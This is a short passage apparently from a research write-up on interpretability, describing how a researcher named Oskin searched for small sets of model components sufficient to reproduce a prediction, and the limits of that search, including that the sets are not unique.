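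Oskin found the sufficient sets with a search that repeatedly checks whether the model still gives the known answer. He left out the 12 per cent of predictions that the model could make with only the token's embedding and no components at that position. The search shows that small sufficient sets exist, but it doesn't provide a score that could identify them in advance. The result also applies to one position at a time, since all other positions run normally and attention can still read from them.

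The sets aren't unique either. When Oskin started the search from random components instead of the highest-ranked ones, it succeeded almost as often and found sets of the same median size, but a fifth of the pairs of sets from the two starting points shared no components. Several separate sets of components can therefore each be enough to produce the same prediction, and removing one may leave another intact.
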